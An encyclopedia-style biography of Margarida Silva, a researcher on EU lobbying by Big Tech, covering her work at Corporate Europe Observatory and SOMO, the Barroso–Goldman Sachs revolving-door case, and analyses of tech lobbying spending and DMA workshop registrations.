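# Margarida Silva: research on corporate lobbying and Big Tech at Corporate Europe Observatory and SOMO

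## Education, two employers and how she works

Margarida Silva studies how large companies, especially digital ones, gain influence over European law. She is Senior Tech Researcher at the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO), a civil society research organisation in Amsterdam. She previously worked at Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying of the European Union. Her main subject is Big Tech, meaning the largest digital companies, mainly Google (owned by Alphabet), Amazon, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. "I research Big Tech's power and campaign to limit it," Silva (2025) writes in her profile on the social network Bluesky.

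Lobbying here means work to influence what the EU institutions decide. In a guide for Portuguese readers, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the number of professional lobbyists at 35,000. Most work for large companies, as employees or through trade associations or hired consultancies. Their combined budgets run to hundreds of millions of euros, perhaps billions. Nobody knows the exact sum, and the Observatory considers this part of the problem. In much of her work, Silva uses public records to estimate such sums more accurately.

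Silva has a bachelor's in Communication Sciences, with a specialisation in journalism, from the Universidade do Porto and a master's in Political Communication from Goldsmiths, University of London. Her SOMO staff page lists both degrees but gives no dates for them or for either job. SOMO still listed her as "Researcher" in November 2024, so her senior title is recent. The rest of the chronology has to come from bylines and press quotes.

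### Corporate Europe Observatory

Silva was working at the Observatory by 31 March 2017, when she signed *Complaint about maladministration* (2017) and gave an Observatory email address. She signed it on behalf of the Alliance for Lobbying Transparency and Ethics Regulation (ALTER-EU), a coalition of civil society groups and trade unions that included the Observatory. The complaint concerned the revolving door, the movement of people between public office and the companies it affects. A week later she published an article on the same subject, *Beyond the scandals* (2017), whose author's note describes her as "a researcher and campaigner".

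That double title is normal there. Seven staff members held it in late 2024, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Who we are*. The group has worked since 1997 to expose and challenge the privileged access that corporations and their lobby groups have in EU policy-making. Its researchers gather evidence about particular companies or officials, publish it, and then demand a change in the rules. Silva's April 2017 article follows this pattern, moving from cases of former commissioners and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who took corporate jobs to a call for stricter rules than the minimum in the UN Convention against Corruption.

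The Observatory's money comes from individual donors and foundations. In 2017, while Silva was there, it took no corporate funding and no public funding from the EU or elsewhere, as Lundy wrote in *Lobby Planet Brussels*, the group's guide to the lobbying scene. It still refused EU and corporate money in 2024. Its grants that year included €149,000 from the Adessium Foundation, a Dutch family foundation, and €129,570 from the Open Society Initiative for Europe, part of the network that George Soros set up. Another €70,167 came from Reset, a funder whose stated goal is "to stop Big Tech companies from profiting off public harm". The policy means the Observatory takes no money from the companies it investigates, but it is not neutral about them and, as a campaign group, doesn't need to claim to be.

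The Observatory publishes many articles without a byline, so it is hard to say how much of its output in those years is Silva's. She is named on the two 2017 texts, on a request for European Commission documents later that year, and as one of the eight members of the editorial team behind ALTER-EU's *Corporate capture in Europe* (2018). She also spoke for the group in the press, for example in Euronews' *Letter confirms Barroso hotel meeting with EU official* (February 2018).

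By 2021 she had moved from studying officials who change jobs to studying the technology industry. That August she, Max Bank, Felix Duffy and Verena Leyendecker released *The Lobby Network* (2021), a study of the industry's lobbying that the Observatory published jointly with LobbyControl, a German lobbying watchdog. She went on to work regularly with Bank, a researcher and campaigner at LobbyControl. The two appeared in the same episode of a podcast, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech Lobby versus EU Democracy*, and together wrote *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* (2021) for Social Europe, an online magazine. They later wrote an article with Oliver Roethig and Bram Vranken, who covers Big Tech at the Observatory. It backed a call by MEPs to bar Amazon's lobbyists from the European Parliament.

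### Two laws on digital platforms

The 2021 study came out while the EU institutions were debating two laws that feature in most of Silva's later work. One of them, the Digital Services Act (DSA), sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content and the risks their services create. Political scientists have studied the lobbying over it as a case of "voice", the attempt by companies facing costly new rules to talk decision-makers out of them. *Platform lobbying*, a scholarly article on the DSA, uses this idea. It cites the study by Bank, Silva and their co-authors as part of its evidence that the technology sector now outspends older lobbies such as tobacco and pharmaceuticals.

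The Digital Markets Act (DMA) addresses market power by setting rules of conduct for the largest platforms, whose owners the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Among other things, gatekeepers must let rival companies connect to some of their services. Privacy International's *Interoperability, Privacy, and the Limits of the Digital Markets Act* treats this duty as useful but risky for users' privacy and security if regulators handle it carelessly.

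Opponents of the DMA object that it singles companies out. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think-tank whose supporters include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, argued in August 2022 that the law put "precaution over innovation" and banned useful practices merely because a gatekeeper engaged in them. Silva's colleague Misa Norigami reports this argument in SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. The objection describes the law fairly enough, since the duties follow from designation and the Commission need not first prove that a practice did harm. Whether this is a fault depends on how well the older method works, in which a competition authority investigates one company's conduct after the event. Under that method, the Commission's inquiries into Amazon's treatment of independent sellers began in 2019 and ended in December 2022 with binding promises and no fine.

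### SOMO

Silva moved from Corporate Europe Observatory to SOMO between August 2021 and December 2022, probably before the autumn of 2022. The Observatory's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) quoted her as its researcher in August 2021. The first dates for her at SOMO come from publications on the Amazon inquiries. SOMO's *The EU should not give in to Amazon's weak commitments*, an article of September 2022, lists her as the contact, but the contact box may have been updated later. The December 2022 date is firmer, because Balanced Economy Project and SOMO's *Civil society organisations concerned weaknesses in Amazon settlement remain unresolved* (2022) identifies her as "Margarida Silva from SOMO". Her articles for Social Europe don't narrow the range, because the magazine attaches her current SOMO profile even to those she wrote in 2021.

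SOMO calls itself an "action-oriented research NGO" on the power of multinational companies. Its aims on technology go well beyond lobbying rules. SOMO's *Challenging Big Tech* calls for tighter control of mergers, stronger protection for workers and small businesses that depend on the platforms, public investment in alternatives, and eventually a break-up of the companies. The Observatory had already argued in an August 2021 statement that the industry's political power came partly from its market power, so the move was less of a change for Silva than it may seem. At SOMO she could work on the market directly.

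SOMO's research often goes to a competition authority. In September 2022 SOMO and eleven other NGOs and trade unions asked the Commission to reject the promises Amazon was offering to end the inquiries. The Commission got a revised offer from Amazon and accepted it. Silva called the result "an improvement to Amazon's original offer" but doubted that anyone could monitor it properly. SOMO and its partner, the anti-monopoly group Balanced Economy Project, had wanted Amazon to separate its marketplace from its retail business, but they did not get this.

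SOMO, the Balanced Economy Project, Foxglove and the Open Markets Institute got more of what they wanted in the next case, when they objected to Amazon's plan to buy iRobot, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners. The Commission opened an in-depth investigation in July 2023, and Amazon abandoned the purchase in January 2024. Silva wrote in *European Commission will investigate in-depth Amazon's takeover of iRobot* that the decision to investigate "echoes SOMO's concerns". "Echoes" is a good choice of verb because it claims only that the two agreed. Their agreement does not show that the objection influenced the Commission, which has its own economists and had been investigating Amazon for years.

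### Registers, document requests and company accounts

Silva draws most of her evidence from three kinds of record. The first to appear in her work is the Transparency Register, the public list in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their spending, staff and clients. The European Parliament and the Commission set it up together in 2011. It held just over 10,000 organisations by October 2016, when Frans Timmermans, then the Commission's first vice-president, presented a plan to make it mandatory. His speech is in the Parliament's record of the debate, *Interinstitutionelle Vereinbarung über ein Transparenzregister* (2016).

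LobbyFacts' *Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, a summary of the Observatory's own register entry, lists lobbying costs of between €100,000 and €199,999 for 2020, and ten people whose lobbying work added up to 2.75 full-time posts. Organisations report these costs themselves, and only as a range, so a total built from many such entries is also inexact and self-reported. In March 2017, more than 100 NGOs asked MEPs to meet only registered lobbyists and to give the register's secretariat more resources to improve the data, as Šelih reported in *More than 100 NGOs call on Parliament to take action* (2017).

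Silva gets round some of this by comparing the declared figures with the Commission's published lists of meetings. In the 2017 complaint she noted that the steelmaker ArcelorMittal declared over €1.5 million a year in lobbying costs and had held 45 high-level meetings with the Commission since December 2014. One can tell from these figures that the company spends heavily and has access to the Commission, but not what anyone said in the meetings. She kept using the register after she changed jobs. SOMO's *Feeling pressure, Amazon ramps up its EU lobbying* is based on a joint analysis of Amazon's declarations by the Observatory, LobbyControl and SOMO.

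A researcher can file an access-to-documents request to find out what happened in a meeting. Under Regulation 1049/2001, anyone in the EU may ask an EU institution for documents it holds, and the institution has 15 working days to answer, with a possible extension. On 27 October 2017 Silva, who signed as da Silva (2017), asked the Commission for all exchanges since June 2016 between Commissioner Jyrki Katainen, his staff and the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Margarida Silva is a common name in Portugal, but the Observatory's initials and Brussels address under the request leave little doubt that she sent it. The Commission sent a holding reply on 21 November, the day of the deadline, and answered on 11 December.

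She then compared the list of documents with Katainen's public diary. The diary showed a meeting with Goldman Sachs on 25 October about trade and defence policy, but the list included no documents about it. When she asked why, the Commission replied that none existed and that the two sides had arranged the meeting by phone. She wrote again, pointing out that the Commission's own ethics guide told staff to take precautions with lobbyists who might harm its reputation. The Commission checked with Katainen's office and gave the same answer. Katainen later confirmed in a letter to the Observatory that he had met José Manuel Barroso, the former Commission president whom Goldman Sachs had hired.

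A request of this kind can only produce documents that somebody wrote. In this case the absence of notes became the main finding, but only because a public diary listed the meeting. The other weakness is delay, and campaigners are not the only people who complain about it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the EU institutions, has called access to documents "a persistent and important challenge" and warned that officials may come to see transparency mainly as an administrative burden.

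The third method, which Silva has used most at SOMO, is to follow money through a company's accounts, subsidiaries and price lists. Her 2023 SOMO report on Amazon's marketplace, *Amazon's European chokehold*, traced the company's European structure and found that independent sellers paid it €23.5 billion in service fees in 2022, up from €7.6 billion five years earlier. That total alone proves little about market power, because fees also rise when sellers sell more, so Silva also looked at prices. According to SOMO's summary of the report, Amazon continuously raised its logistics charges over the period, more than doubling them in some categories. Silva reads the two findings together as "monopoly rent", income a company can extract because its customers have nowhere else to go. The price data support that reading much more strongly than the fee total does, though a full test would also need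 Amazon's costs.

### The AI fellowship

Silva applied the same method to artificial intelligence with a fellowship from the philanthropic European AI & Society Fund. Her project traced how money moves through the generative AI value chain, which consists of the chips, computing infrastructure, data work, models and sales channels a company needs to build and sell systems that produce text or images. She wanted to find the chokepoints, the stages at which a start-up has little choice but to deal with a Big Tech company. The project also covered the workers behind the systems and how AI companies expect to make money, subjects that competition policy usually leaves aside. The fund saw it as a way to connect people working on competition, labour and digital rights, who do not always read each other's work.

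Çağrı Çavuş, who has a background in digital competition law, supported her in the work, as did SOMO colleagues experienced in untangling complex corporate structures. The main result was a study of twelve AI start-ups. Silva announced the findings on Bluesky in July 2025, which is the correct date, although the fund's website dates the study to July 2023. She has since returned to labour issues, publishing *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* in March 2026. It covers the outsourcing firms and online platforms through which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia obtain the labelled data their AI products need.

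## The revolving door and the Barroso case

The "revolving door" refers to officials leaving public office for the companies or lobby groups it affects, and to regulators hiring from industry. Silva's work on it in 2017 and 2018 dealt with people leaving the EU institutions, above all José Manuel Barroso, who was president of the European Commission from 2004 to 2014 and joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2016.

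The objection to such moves is that commissioners leave office with inside knowledge of policy and friends who still make it, and an employer gains both by hiring them. The Ad Hoc Ethical Committee, the three-member panel that advised the Commission on these jobs, accepted much of this. Its *Request for an opinion concerning the appointment of former President Barroso* (2016) lists the risks as conflicts of interest, the commercial use of knowledge gained in office and the sharing of networks. Former commissioners have a lifelong duty of confidentiality, but the committee doubted that this was enough. Silva thought former presidents posed the greatest danger. She said in ALTER-EU's *EU Commission confirms Barroso lobbies for Goldman Sachs, must re-assess case* (2018) that they surpass every other outsider in "insider know-how, contacts and lingering influence". In the same press release,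 Myriam Douo of Friends of the Earth Europe said that such access undermines democracy because only insiders can get it.

The committee countered that the risks shrink with time and that former commissioners have a legitimate interest in continuing their careers, including in business. A fixed period balances the risks against that interest. Under the Code of Conduct then in force, it lasted 18 months, during which former commissioners had to notify the Commission of any new job and could not lobby it on matters from their old portfolios. The committee called this a "cooling-off period", which is misleading because the code did not stop anyone from taking a job. Euronews made the same mistake when it reported that departing commissioners must now wait two years before starting new work.

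The code is based on Article 245 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires commissioners to behave with "integrity and discretion" in accepting posts after they leave. This duty has no time limit, and the Court of Justice can take away the pension of anyone who breaches it. The argument for a fixed period therefore depends on how much the treaty still restricts former commissioners after that period ends, a question raised by Barroso's new job.

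### The promise not to lobby

Goldman Sachs announced on 8 July 2016 that Barroso would become non-executive chairman of its international arm and advise on its business with clients. He had left office twenty months earlier, so he did not have to notify the Commission and did not do so. The choice of bank added to the criticism, because critics blamed Goldman Sachs for its part in the financial crisis and for helping Greece disguise its debts, and Barroso had led the Commission through both affairs. More than 150,000 people signed a protest petition started by current and former EU staff.

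Jean-Claude Juncker, Barroso's successor, asked him for details and announced that the Commission would in future receive him as an "interest representative", meaning a lobbyist. Barroso replied on 13 September that he had "not been engaged to lobby on behalf of Goldman Sachs" and did not intend to.

The ethics committee gave its opinion on 26 October. It had no doubt that Barroso's old responsibilities were relevant to his new job, and expected his knowledge of the banking crisis to be "precious for Goldman Sachs". It also thought he had shown poor judgement. But it said there were "not sufficient grounds" to find a breach of the treaty, mainly because the 18 months were over, and added that his commitment not to lobby satisfied the duty of integrity and discretion. It said it was not responsible for deciding whether the code was strict enough.

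The committee had taken Barroso's word for what the job involved. It did not interview him or ask for his contract, although in another case it had asked a former commissioner for the relevant contract clause. His promise therefore mattered a great deal. Unlike the lobbying ban in the code, it had no end date.

### The hotel meeting and Katainen's letter

On 25 October 2017 Barroso met Jyrki Katainen, the Commission vice-president for jobs, growth, investment and competitiveness, at the Silken Berlaymont hotel in Brussels. Politico's *Brussels Playbook* newsletter reported the next day that it had "spotted" them. According to ALTER-EU (2018), several people, including members of the coalition, then asked Katainen on social media why he had not registered the meeting. Later that day the meeting appeared in his public diary, but the entry named only the bank and not Barroso. Silva filed her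 document request on 27 October, and it produced no record of the conversation.

ALTER-EU then asked Katainen directly. He replied on 31 January 2018 in a letter to Silva, whom Parrock names as the recipient in *Former EU commission president lobbies for Goldman Sachs in Brussels*. "Indeed, I met with Mr Barroso from Goldman Sachs," he wrote, as quoted by Teffer (2018) in *Commissioner Katainen confirms Barroso lobbied him*. He said they had been alone and had "mostly discussed trade and defence matters". Barroso had asked for the meeting, and Katainen had taken no notes because he usually doesn't.

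On 20 February, ALTER-EU published the letter and sent the Commission a formal complaint. It argued that Barroso had broken his promise, that the ethics committee's opinion was therefore void, and that the committee should review the job again with proper powers to investigate. It also accused Katainen of ignoring Juncker's instructions and the Commission's ethics guide, which advises staff to meet lobbyists on Commission premises with a colleague present.

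ALTER-EU overstated its point about the guide, which addresses staff and calls for a written record only where a meeting yields important information or may lead to action. Silva told Euronews that Juncker's instructions covered commissioners "in our interpretation", a fair qualification. She complained that Katainen had not been careful with the institution's reputation, "meeting him in a hotel, alone".

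Silva was more careful than her own coalition, ALTER-EU, about what the letter proved. ALTER-EU called it "proof" that Barroso had broken his word, while Silva said it "strongly suggests" he was lobbying for the bank. Her wording fits the evidence better, since Katainen had confirmed the company, the place and the subject but not that Barroso had asked for anything. In 2018 she also asked for the bank's exchanges with another commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, and obtained part of what she requested (da Silva, 2018, *Meetings with Goldman Sachs*).

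### A beer between friends

On the day the letter came out, Katainen told EUobserver, "We are friends," and denied that Barroso had lobbied him. He gave MEPs a longer account in a European Parliament debate on 28 February. He said Barroso had suggested a coffee in a personal capacity, and he had proposed a beer instead. The two had worked together through the financial crisis, when Katainen was Finland's finance minister and then its prime minister.

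Katainen said he had done most of the talking. He described the EU's plans for defence research and military cooperation, listed the countries it was negotiating trade deals with, and hoped that Barroso, who travelled and lectured widely, would "spread the word". He had entered the meeting in his diary under Goldman Sachs because Juncker wanted every meeting with Barroso on the record and the Commission publishes the names of organisations, not their representatives. This explains the diary entry but not why Katainen himself wrote of "Mr Barroso from Goldman Sachs" three months later, though he may only have been echoing the question.

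Several MEPs found the account contradictory. Dennis de Jong, speaking for the left-wing GUE/NGL group, reminded Katainen that the Commission's policy was to treat Barroso as a lobbyist, "not as a friend, not as a beer drinker". Paulo Rangel, of the centre-right EPP, thought the debate was better suited to a reality show than a parliament. Sven Giegold, a Green, acknowledged that the Commission disclosed more about its meetings than Parliament or the member states did, and said nobody wanted to forbid friends from meeting. He was concerned that Barroso could move to Goldman Sachs at all, and that the Commission still appointed the committee that judged such moves.

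The Commission's chief spokesman, Margaritis Schinas, called the meeting "entirely legal" and pointed out that it took place 36 months after Barroso left, when the limit was 18. The Commission's secretary-general, Martin Selmayr, replied to ALTER-EU in March. According to Maurice, in *Commission sticks to its line on Barroso case*, Selmayr wrote that Barroso had not lobbied, and that publishing every meeting with him did not turn every meeting into lobbying. He did not answer the request for a reassessment. Schinas was right about the code's time limit, but Barroso's promise had no time limit, so whether he kept it depends on whether Selmayr was right that no lobbying took place.

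### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, was by then close to finishing the inquiry she had opened into the affair in February 2017. She had received complaints from the EU staff behind the petition, two law professors and ALTER-EU. ALTER-EU's complaint is almost certainly the one Silva signed on 31 March 2017, after the inquiry had begun.

In recommendations of 6 March 2018, the European Ombudsman (2018) found maladministration because the Commission had taken no formal decision after receiving the ethics committee's opinion. In other cases the Commission had taken such a decision, sometimes with restrictions that the committee had not suggested. O'Reilly recommended that the Commission send the case back to the committee and then decide formally whether Barroso's job complied with the treaty. She also asked the Commission to consider barring him from lobbying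 it for some further years.

Katainen's letter to Silva played no part in the finding of maladministration. The Commission's failure dated from late 2016, a year before Barroso and Katainen met, and by January 2018 O'Reilly's team had already proposed to her how to proceed. The letter did not bring about stricter rules either. Juncker announced a new code in September 2017, and it took effect on 1 February 2018, almost three weeks before ALTER-EU published the letter. The code extended both the notification period and the lobbying ban to two years for commissioners and three for presidents. O'Reilly did not think it went far enough to "prevent a Barroso-like situation arising in the future", according to The Irish Times' *EU ombudsman calls for review of Barroso’s Goldman Sachs role* (2018).

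The letter does bear on the recommendation to send the case back, because O'Reilly cited it for the facts of the meeting. She justified the recommendation by "recent apparent lobbying" and by the weight the committee had given to Barroso's promise. Silva confirmed the meeting rather than discovering it, since Politico had already named both men and the bank was already listed in Katainen's diary. But the confirmation came from the vice-president himself, who added that no one else was there and no one took notes.

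O'Reilly did not find that Barroso had lobbied. She wrote that, without a record, the exact nature of the meeting was unclear. Douo went well beyond this in Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU Ombudsman demands action on Barrosogate* (2018), welcoming O'Reilly's "recognition" that Barroso had broken his commitment.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as lobbying. The Commission took it to mean activity intended to influence policy, and Katainen said Barroso mostly listened. O'Reilly answered that lobbyists also meet officials to collect information their employers can use, so it hardly mattered who did the talking. A private briefing on EU trade and defence plans could well interest an investment bank, but neither O'Reilly nor ALTER-EU produced evidence that Barroso passed any of it on.

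In a letter to O'Reilly of 12 March, Barroso (2018) called her recommendations a "thinly veiled ad personam political attack". He wrote that he had scrupulously respected the rules, as the ethics committee and the EU's anti-fraud office had both confirmed, and that the meeting was private. Goldman Sachs had stated publicly that he did not represent it in dealings with EU officials. He objected that O'Reilly had not asked him about the meeting before relying on it, and that a meeting in late 2017 did not belong in an inquiry into how the Commission handled his appointment in 2016. The finding of maladministration did not depend on the meeting, so the last objection, which would otherwise be strong, does not undermine it. The objection has less force against a recommendation about what the Commission should do next.

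O'Reilly replied the next day. In a second letter, which the European Ombudsman also published, Barroso thanked her for confirming that she had not reached a legal conclusion about his conduct or concluded that the meeting involved lobbying. He said he did not object to a formal decision by the Commission.

The European Commission rejected the finding and both recommendations in its *Commission reply to the recommendations and suggestions of the European Ombudsman*, sent on 7 May. It saw no need for a decision because the committee had established no violation, and it accepted Katainen's explanation of the meeting. It considered a three-year lobbying ban sufficient, "also in the present case". By then, more than three years had passed since Barroso's term ended on 31 October 2014. If the code had contained a three-year ban at the time, it would have covered the hotel meeting, which took place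 six days before the ban would have expired.

The Commission also turned down five other suggestions. For example, O'Reilly wanted the ethics committee to be able to open cases itself and to exclude the Commission's special advisers. Two of the committee's three members had held such posts when they joined.

The European Ombudsman (2018) closed the inquiry on 20 July by confirming the finding and the recommendations. O'Reilly had no power to enforce them, and the Commission did not change its position. Her decision includes a good answer to the argument for a fixed period, at least for presidents. She wrote that an institution will always treat its former head with respect, however long ago that person left, so the privileged access doesn't diminish with time. For other commissioners, she accepted that the risk falls with time, but she still wanted them to report new jobs for several years.

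### From job moves to corporate capture

A longer ban might have kept Barroso away from Katainen, but it would not have addressed most of ALTER-EU's concerns. In September 2018 the coalition published *Corporate capture in Europe*. Silva was on the editorial team but is not named as the author of any of the report's eight case studies. ALTER-EU uses "corporate capture" to mean business influence so extreme that decisions in a whole policy field tend to serve an industry, often against the public interest.

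ALTER-EU identifies capture by ten signs, most of which it finds in each case study. Conflicts of interest, including revolving-door cases, are only one of the ten. Others include privileged access over many years, informal contact at clubs and receptions, and debates framed around ideas such as competitiveness. An industry may also have power over officials because they need its data or fear job losses. Most of this is legal, and much of it would continue even if nobody moved between public office and industry.

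Kenneth Haar of Corporate Europe Observatory gives Barroso a single sentence in the chapter on banking, listing him among several commissioners who went into finance. He then turns to less famous officials. Of the five directors who left the Commission's financial services department between 2008 and 2017, four went to companies they had once overseen or to those companies' lobbyists. These numbers are small, but Haar also points out that about 92% of the department's meetings in the first half of 2016 were with corporate interests, and that banks had many of the seats on the expert groups that advised it. A Commission official defended the make-up of those groups by saying, "If you want financial advice, you don't ask a baker". The official was partly right, because banking rules are highly technical, and the department told ALTER-EU that it struggled to find civil society groups with the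 means to take part. Haar replies that banks have a stake in the rules they advise on.

ALTER-EU's test for capture is loose. It has no firm threshold, and the coalition concedes that one of the ten signs, distance from public attention, applies to almost all EU policy-making. Another sign is that the resulting policies favour industry over the public, but judging this depends on a view of what the public interest requires, which the two sides often dispute. The coalition does not allege complete corporate control in these fields and leaves readers to judge the evidence.

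Because ALTER-EU saw a problem wider than job moves, it asked the Commission to hold fewer meetings with business lobbyists and build up more in-house expertise. For extreme cases, it suggested a firewall modelled on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. Under that convention's guidelines, officials should deal with the industry only as far as is strictly necessary to regulate it.

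## Measuring the technology lobby in Brussels

A firewall between officials and an industry works only if the officials can tell who represents the industry, which is often unclear in technology policy. A company's own employees lobby for it by meeting officials and signing position papers in its name. Its lobby network consists of outside organisations that it hires, funds or belongs to and that also take part in the debate, such as law firms, consultancies, trade associations and think tanks. Silva helped measure both direct lobbying and lobby networks in a 2021 study of the industry's lobbying and a 2024 study of who signed up for the Commission's workshops on the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

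In the 2021 study, Bank and colleagues found that 14 of 98 Brussels lobby consultancies worked for the ten technology companies with the largest lobbying budgets. Google paid 12 consultancies a total of €1.28 million, almost a quarter of its lobbying budget. DigitalEurope, the biggest trade association in the field, declared €1.25 million in lobbying spending, and all five Big Tech companies were members.

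Law firms and economic consultancies are harder to classify, because they also do ordinary legal and expert work. In May 2021 the consultancy Compass Lexecon published a Google-commissioned study criticising the DMA. The next day a speaker from the firm presented the criticism at a think-tank event sponsored by Google. The other participants included an MEP and a national official who dealt with competition policy in the Council, the body of member-state governments. Compass Lexecon was not in the Transparency Register and did not answer LobbyControl's questions.

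Fourteen think tanks and policy groups had close ties to the industry, but a funding link does not prove that a group takes its funder's side. Bruegel, one of the fourteen, called for stricter merger control. The Centre on Regulation in Europe had links to eight of the top ten companies and still published what Bank and colleagues considered a "rather balanced" study of the DMA. Bank and colleagues argue that such funding affects a think tank's work over time, though they don't demonstrate this for Bruegel or the Centre. Their best evidence that companies use think tanks for lobbying is a Google strategy paper, leaked in 2020, which listed several think-tank publications as key moments in Google's campaign.

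### Counting the industry in 2021

To measure the industry as a whole, Bank and colleagues searched the Transparency Register in April 2021 for companies and groups with an interest in the digital economy, and found 1,277 organisations. They kept those that supply digital technology or services, such as hardware, software and telecommunications, and dropped banks, investment firms, publishers, broadcasters and most consultancies. To catch companies the search had missed, they checked a Forbes list of the top 100 digital companies and the membership lists of the main trade associations. Their final list had 612 companies, groups and business associations.

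The spending total covers at least 441 of the 612 organisations. It leaves out 84 that had no register entry, 18 that gave no spending figure, and 69, such as Bayer and Bosch, that work mainly in other industries. The researchers took the bottom of each spending band in the register, except the lowest, where they used the midpoint. On this basis, the industry spent over €97 million a year. It had 1,452 lobbyists, many of them part-time. The German association Bitkom, for example, listed 11 people whose lobbying added up to 4.25 full-time posts.

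Google declared €5.75 million, Facebook €5.5 million, Microsoft €5.25 million, Apple €3.5 million, Huawei €3 million and Amazon €2.75 million. IBM, Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone declared €1.75 million each. Together the ten spent €32.75 million, about 34% of the total, so the study's "almost a third" is slightly too low. The five Big Tech companies accounted for €22.75 million of this, up from €7.3 million in 2013.

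The study compares only the ten biggest spenders in each industry. Technology was well ahead of chemicals (€17.75 million), finance (€12 million) and cars (€9.85 million). These figures don't support Corporate Europe Observatory's announcement that the technology industry's spending "dwarfs all other lobby spending by the private sector", because they are limited evidence about whole industries and don't show how technology compares with all the others combined.

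The researchers also counted 271 meetings since late 2019 between senior Commission staff and outside groups on the DMA, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and related subjects. Companies and their associations had 202, or 75%. NGOs, consumer organisations and trade unions had 52. Two officials, Filomena Chirico and Werner Stengg, together held 158 of the meetings. They told the researchers they made an extra effort to include civil society's views, for instance by double-checking what consumer organisations wanted.

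"Industry" in this count includes more than Big Tech. Google had nine meetings, Facebook seven and Microsoft six. Apple and Amazon were not in the top fifteen, so each had at most four, and the five companies together had at most 30 of the 271 meetings, or 11%. Others near the top included the media group Schibsted and two associations of newspaper and magazine publishers. According to the study, traditional publishers see Big Tech as a threat to their business. Trade associations and consultancies add to Big Tech's share, but Silva and Bank still exaggerated when they wrote in Social Europe that policy-makers were "hearing almost only the arguments of Big Tech".

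### What declared spending can show

A company facing new rules has good reason to spend more on lobbying and seek more meetings, but neither figure measures its influence on the law. The EU adopted the DMA and the DSA while the industry was spending record sums, so the lobbying did not block either law, though it may have softened them. Much of the lobbying was about details. Bank and colleagues quote Google's argument that "overly prescriptive obligations" would soon be out of date in a fast-moving sector, and Apple's warning that a law whose aims it supported could have serious effects on Europe's digital economy. Researchers would have to compare drafts of the law with the companies' proposals, clause by clause, to find out how much such arguments changed it.

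The self-reported figures have other weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that the register's staff check few entries, that the data may be one or two years old, and that companies often leave out their lobbying of national governments on EU law. They call €97 million a conservative estimate because they used the bottom of each band, but it is conservative only if companies don't overstate their costs.

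Some organisations overstate their lobbying spending. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory report in *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) that their complaint about suspicious entries from all industries led to changes worth €47.7 million. Additions made up only €2.45 million of this, and the rest came from reduced or deleted entries. This doesn't prove that overstatement is more common than understatement, because the complaint followed a ranking of organisations that declared at least €1 million, which includes those that overstate their spending but misses many that understate it.

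The two groups have since repeated the 2021 count twice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) put spending at €113 million by 651 organisations. The October 2025 count found €151 million, a rise of 55.6% in four years, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025) lists Meta as the largest spender at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple at €7 million each. TechCentral.ie's *American tech giants strengthen their influence in Brussels* (2025) puts the number of organisations at 733. That is only about 20% more than in 2021, so most of the growth came from higher declared spending per organisation. Inflation and fuller reporting may explain part of it.

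The 2026 ranking gives a lower figure for technology, €73 million, because it includes only the 23 biggest spenders. This figure cannot be added to the earlier series, but it allows a better comparison between industries. On the same basis, finance spent €66.75 million and energy €52 million, so technology leads by much less than the Observatory suggested in 2021.

Meeting records offer a check that doesn't rely on declared costs. Andersen (2026) reports in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* that the Financial Times counted 302 meetings with MEPs and the Commission for Google and 257 for Apple since the 2024 European election, more than for any European company. The companies that report the most spending also have very good access, though it's unclear how much of it the money bought.

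### Who signed up for the DMA workshops

In March 2024 the Commission held six public workshops, one for each of the gatekeepers Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Business users, rivals and campaigners could question each company about how it planned to comply with the DMA. In *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, Silva, Vranken and Bank examined who had registered.

The researchers obtained the list of nearly 4,000 registrations through an access-to-documents request. They converted the PDF into usable data and merged different spellings of the same organisation's name. If an organisation fitted more than one category, such as law firm and economics consultancy, they kept the one on the list. They looked for links between each organisation and a gatekeeper in court records, a legal directory, LobbyFacts, company websites and the gatekeepers' reports to US investors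 on the groups they fund. They counted a law firm as linked if it worked, or had recently worked, for a gatekeeper on competition issues. They could not check individual academics because the list did not name them.

Organisations linked to the gatekeepers made up 21% of the total: law firms 12%, lobby consultancies 4%, trade associations and economic consultancies 2% each, and think tanks 1%. The gatekeepers' own employees added 5%, for a combined share of 26%. Business users and civil society groups with no known link to the gatekeepers made up 20%.

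The researchers call these people "participants", but they counted registrations. Ten Freshfields employees signed up for both the Apple and the Meta workshop, so they presumably count twice. It is also hard to tell from a link what someone wanted from a workshop. Silva and colleagues point out that the digital rights network EDRi received 1.5% of its budget from Apple but still filed DMA complaints against the company. Even gatekeepers' own employees, who made up 5% of the nearly 4,000 registrations, or almost 200, registered only 106 times for their employer's workshop. The others had apparently signed up to follow a rival's.

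The article also compares the two sides' staff. A chart sets 80 people working on the DMA at the Commission against 388 at the Big Tech companies. The second number is the sum of registrations linked to the host company at each workshop:

| Workshop | Own staff | Outside firms and associations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 48 | 65 | 113 |
| Amazon | 13 | 60 | 73 |
| Meta | 10 | 57 | 67 |
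| Apple | 11 | 44 | 55 |
| Microsoft | 15 | 38 | 53 |
| ByteDance | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| All six | 106 | 282 | 388 |

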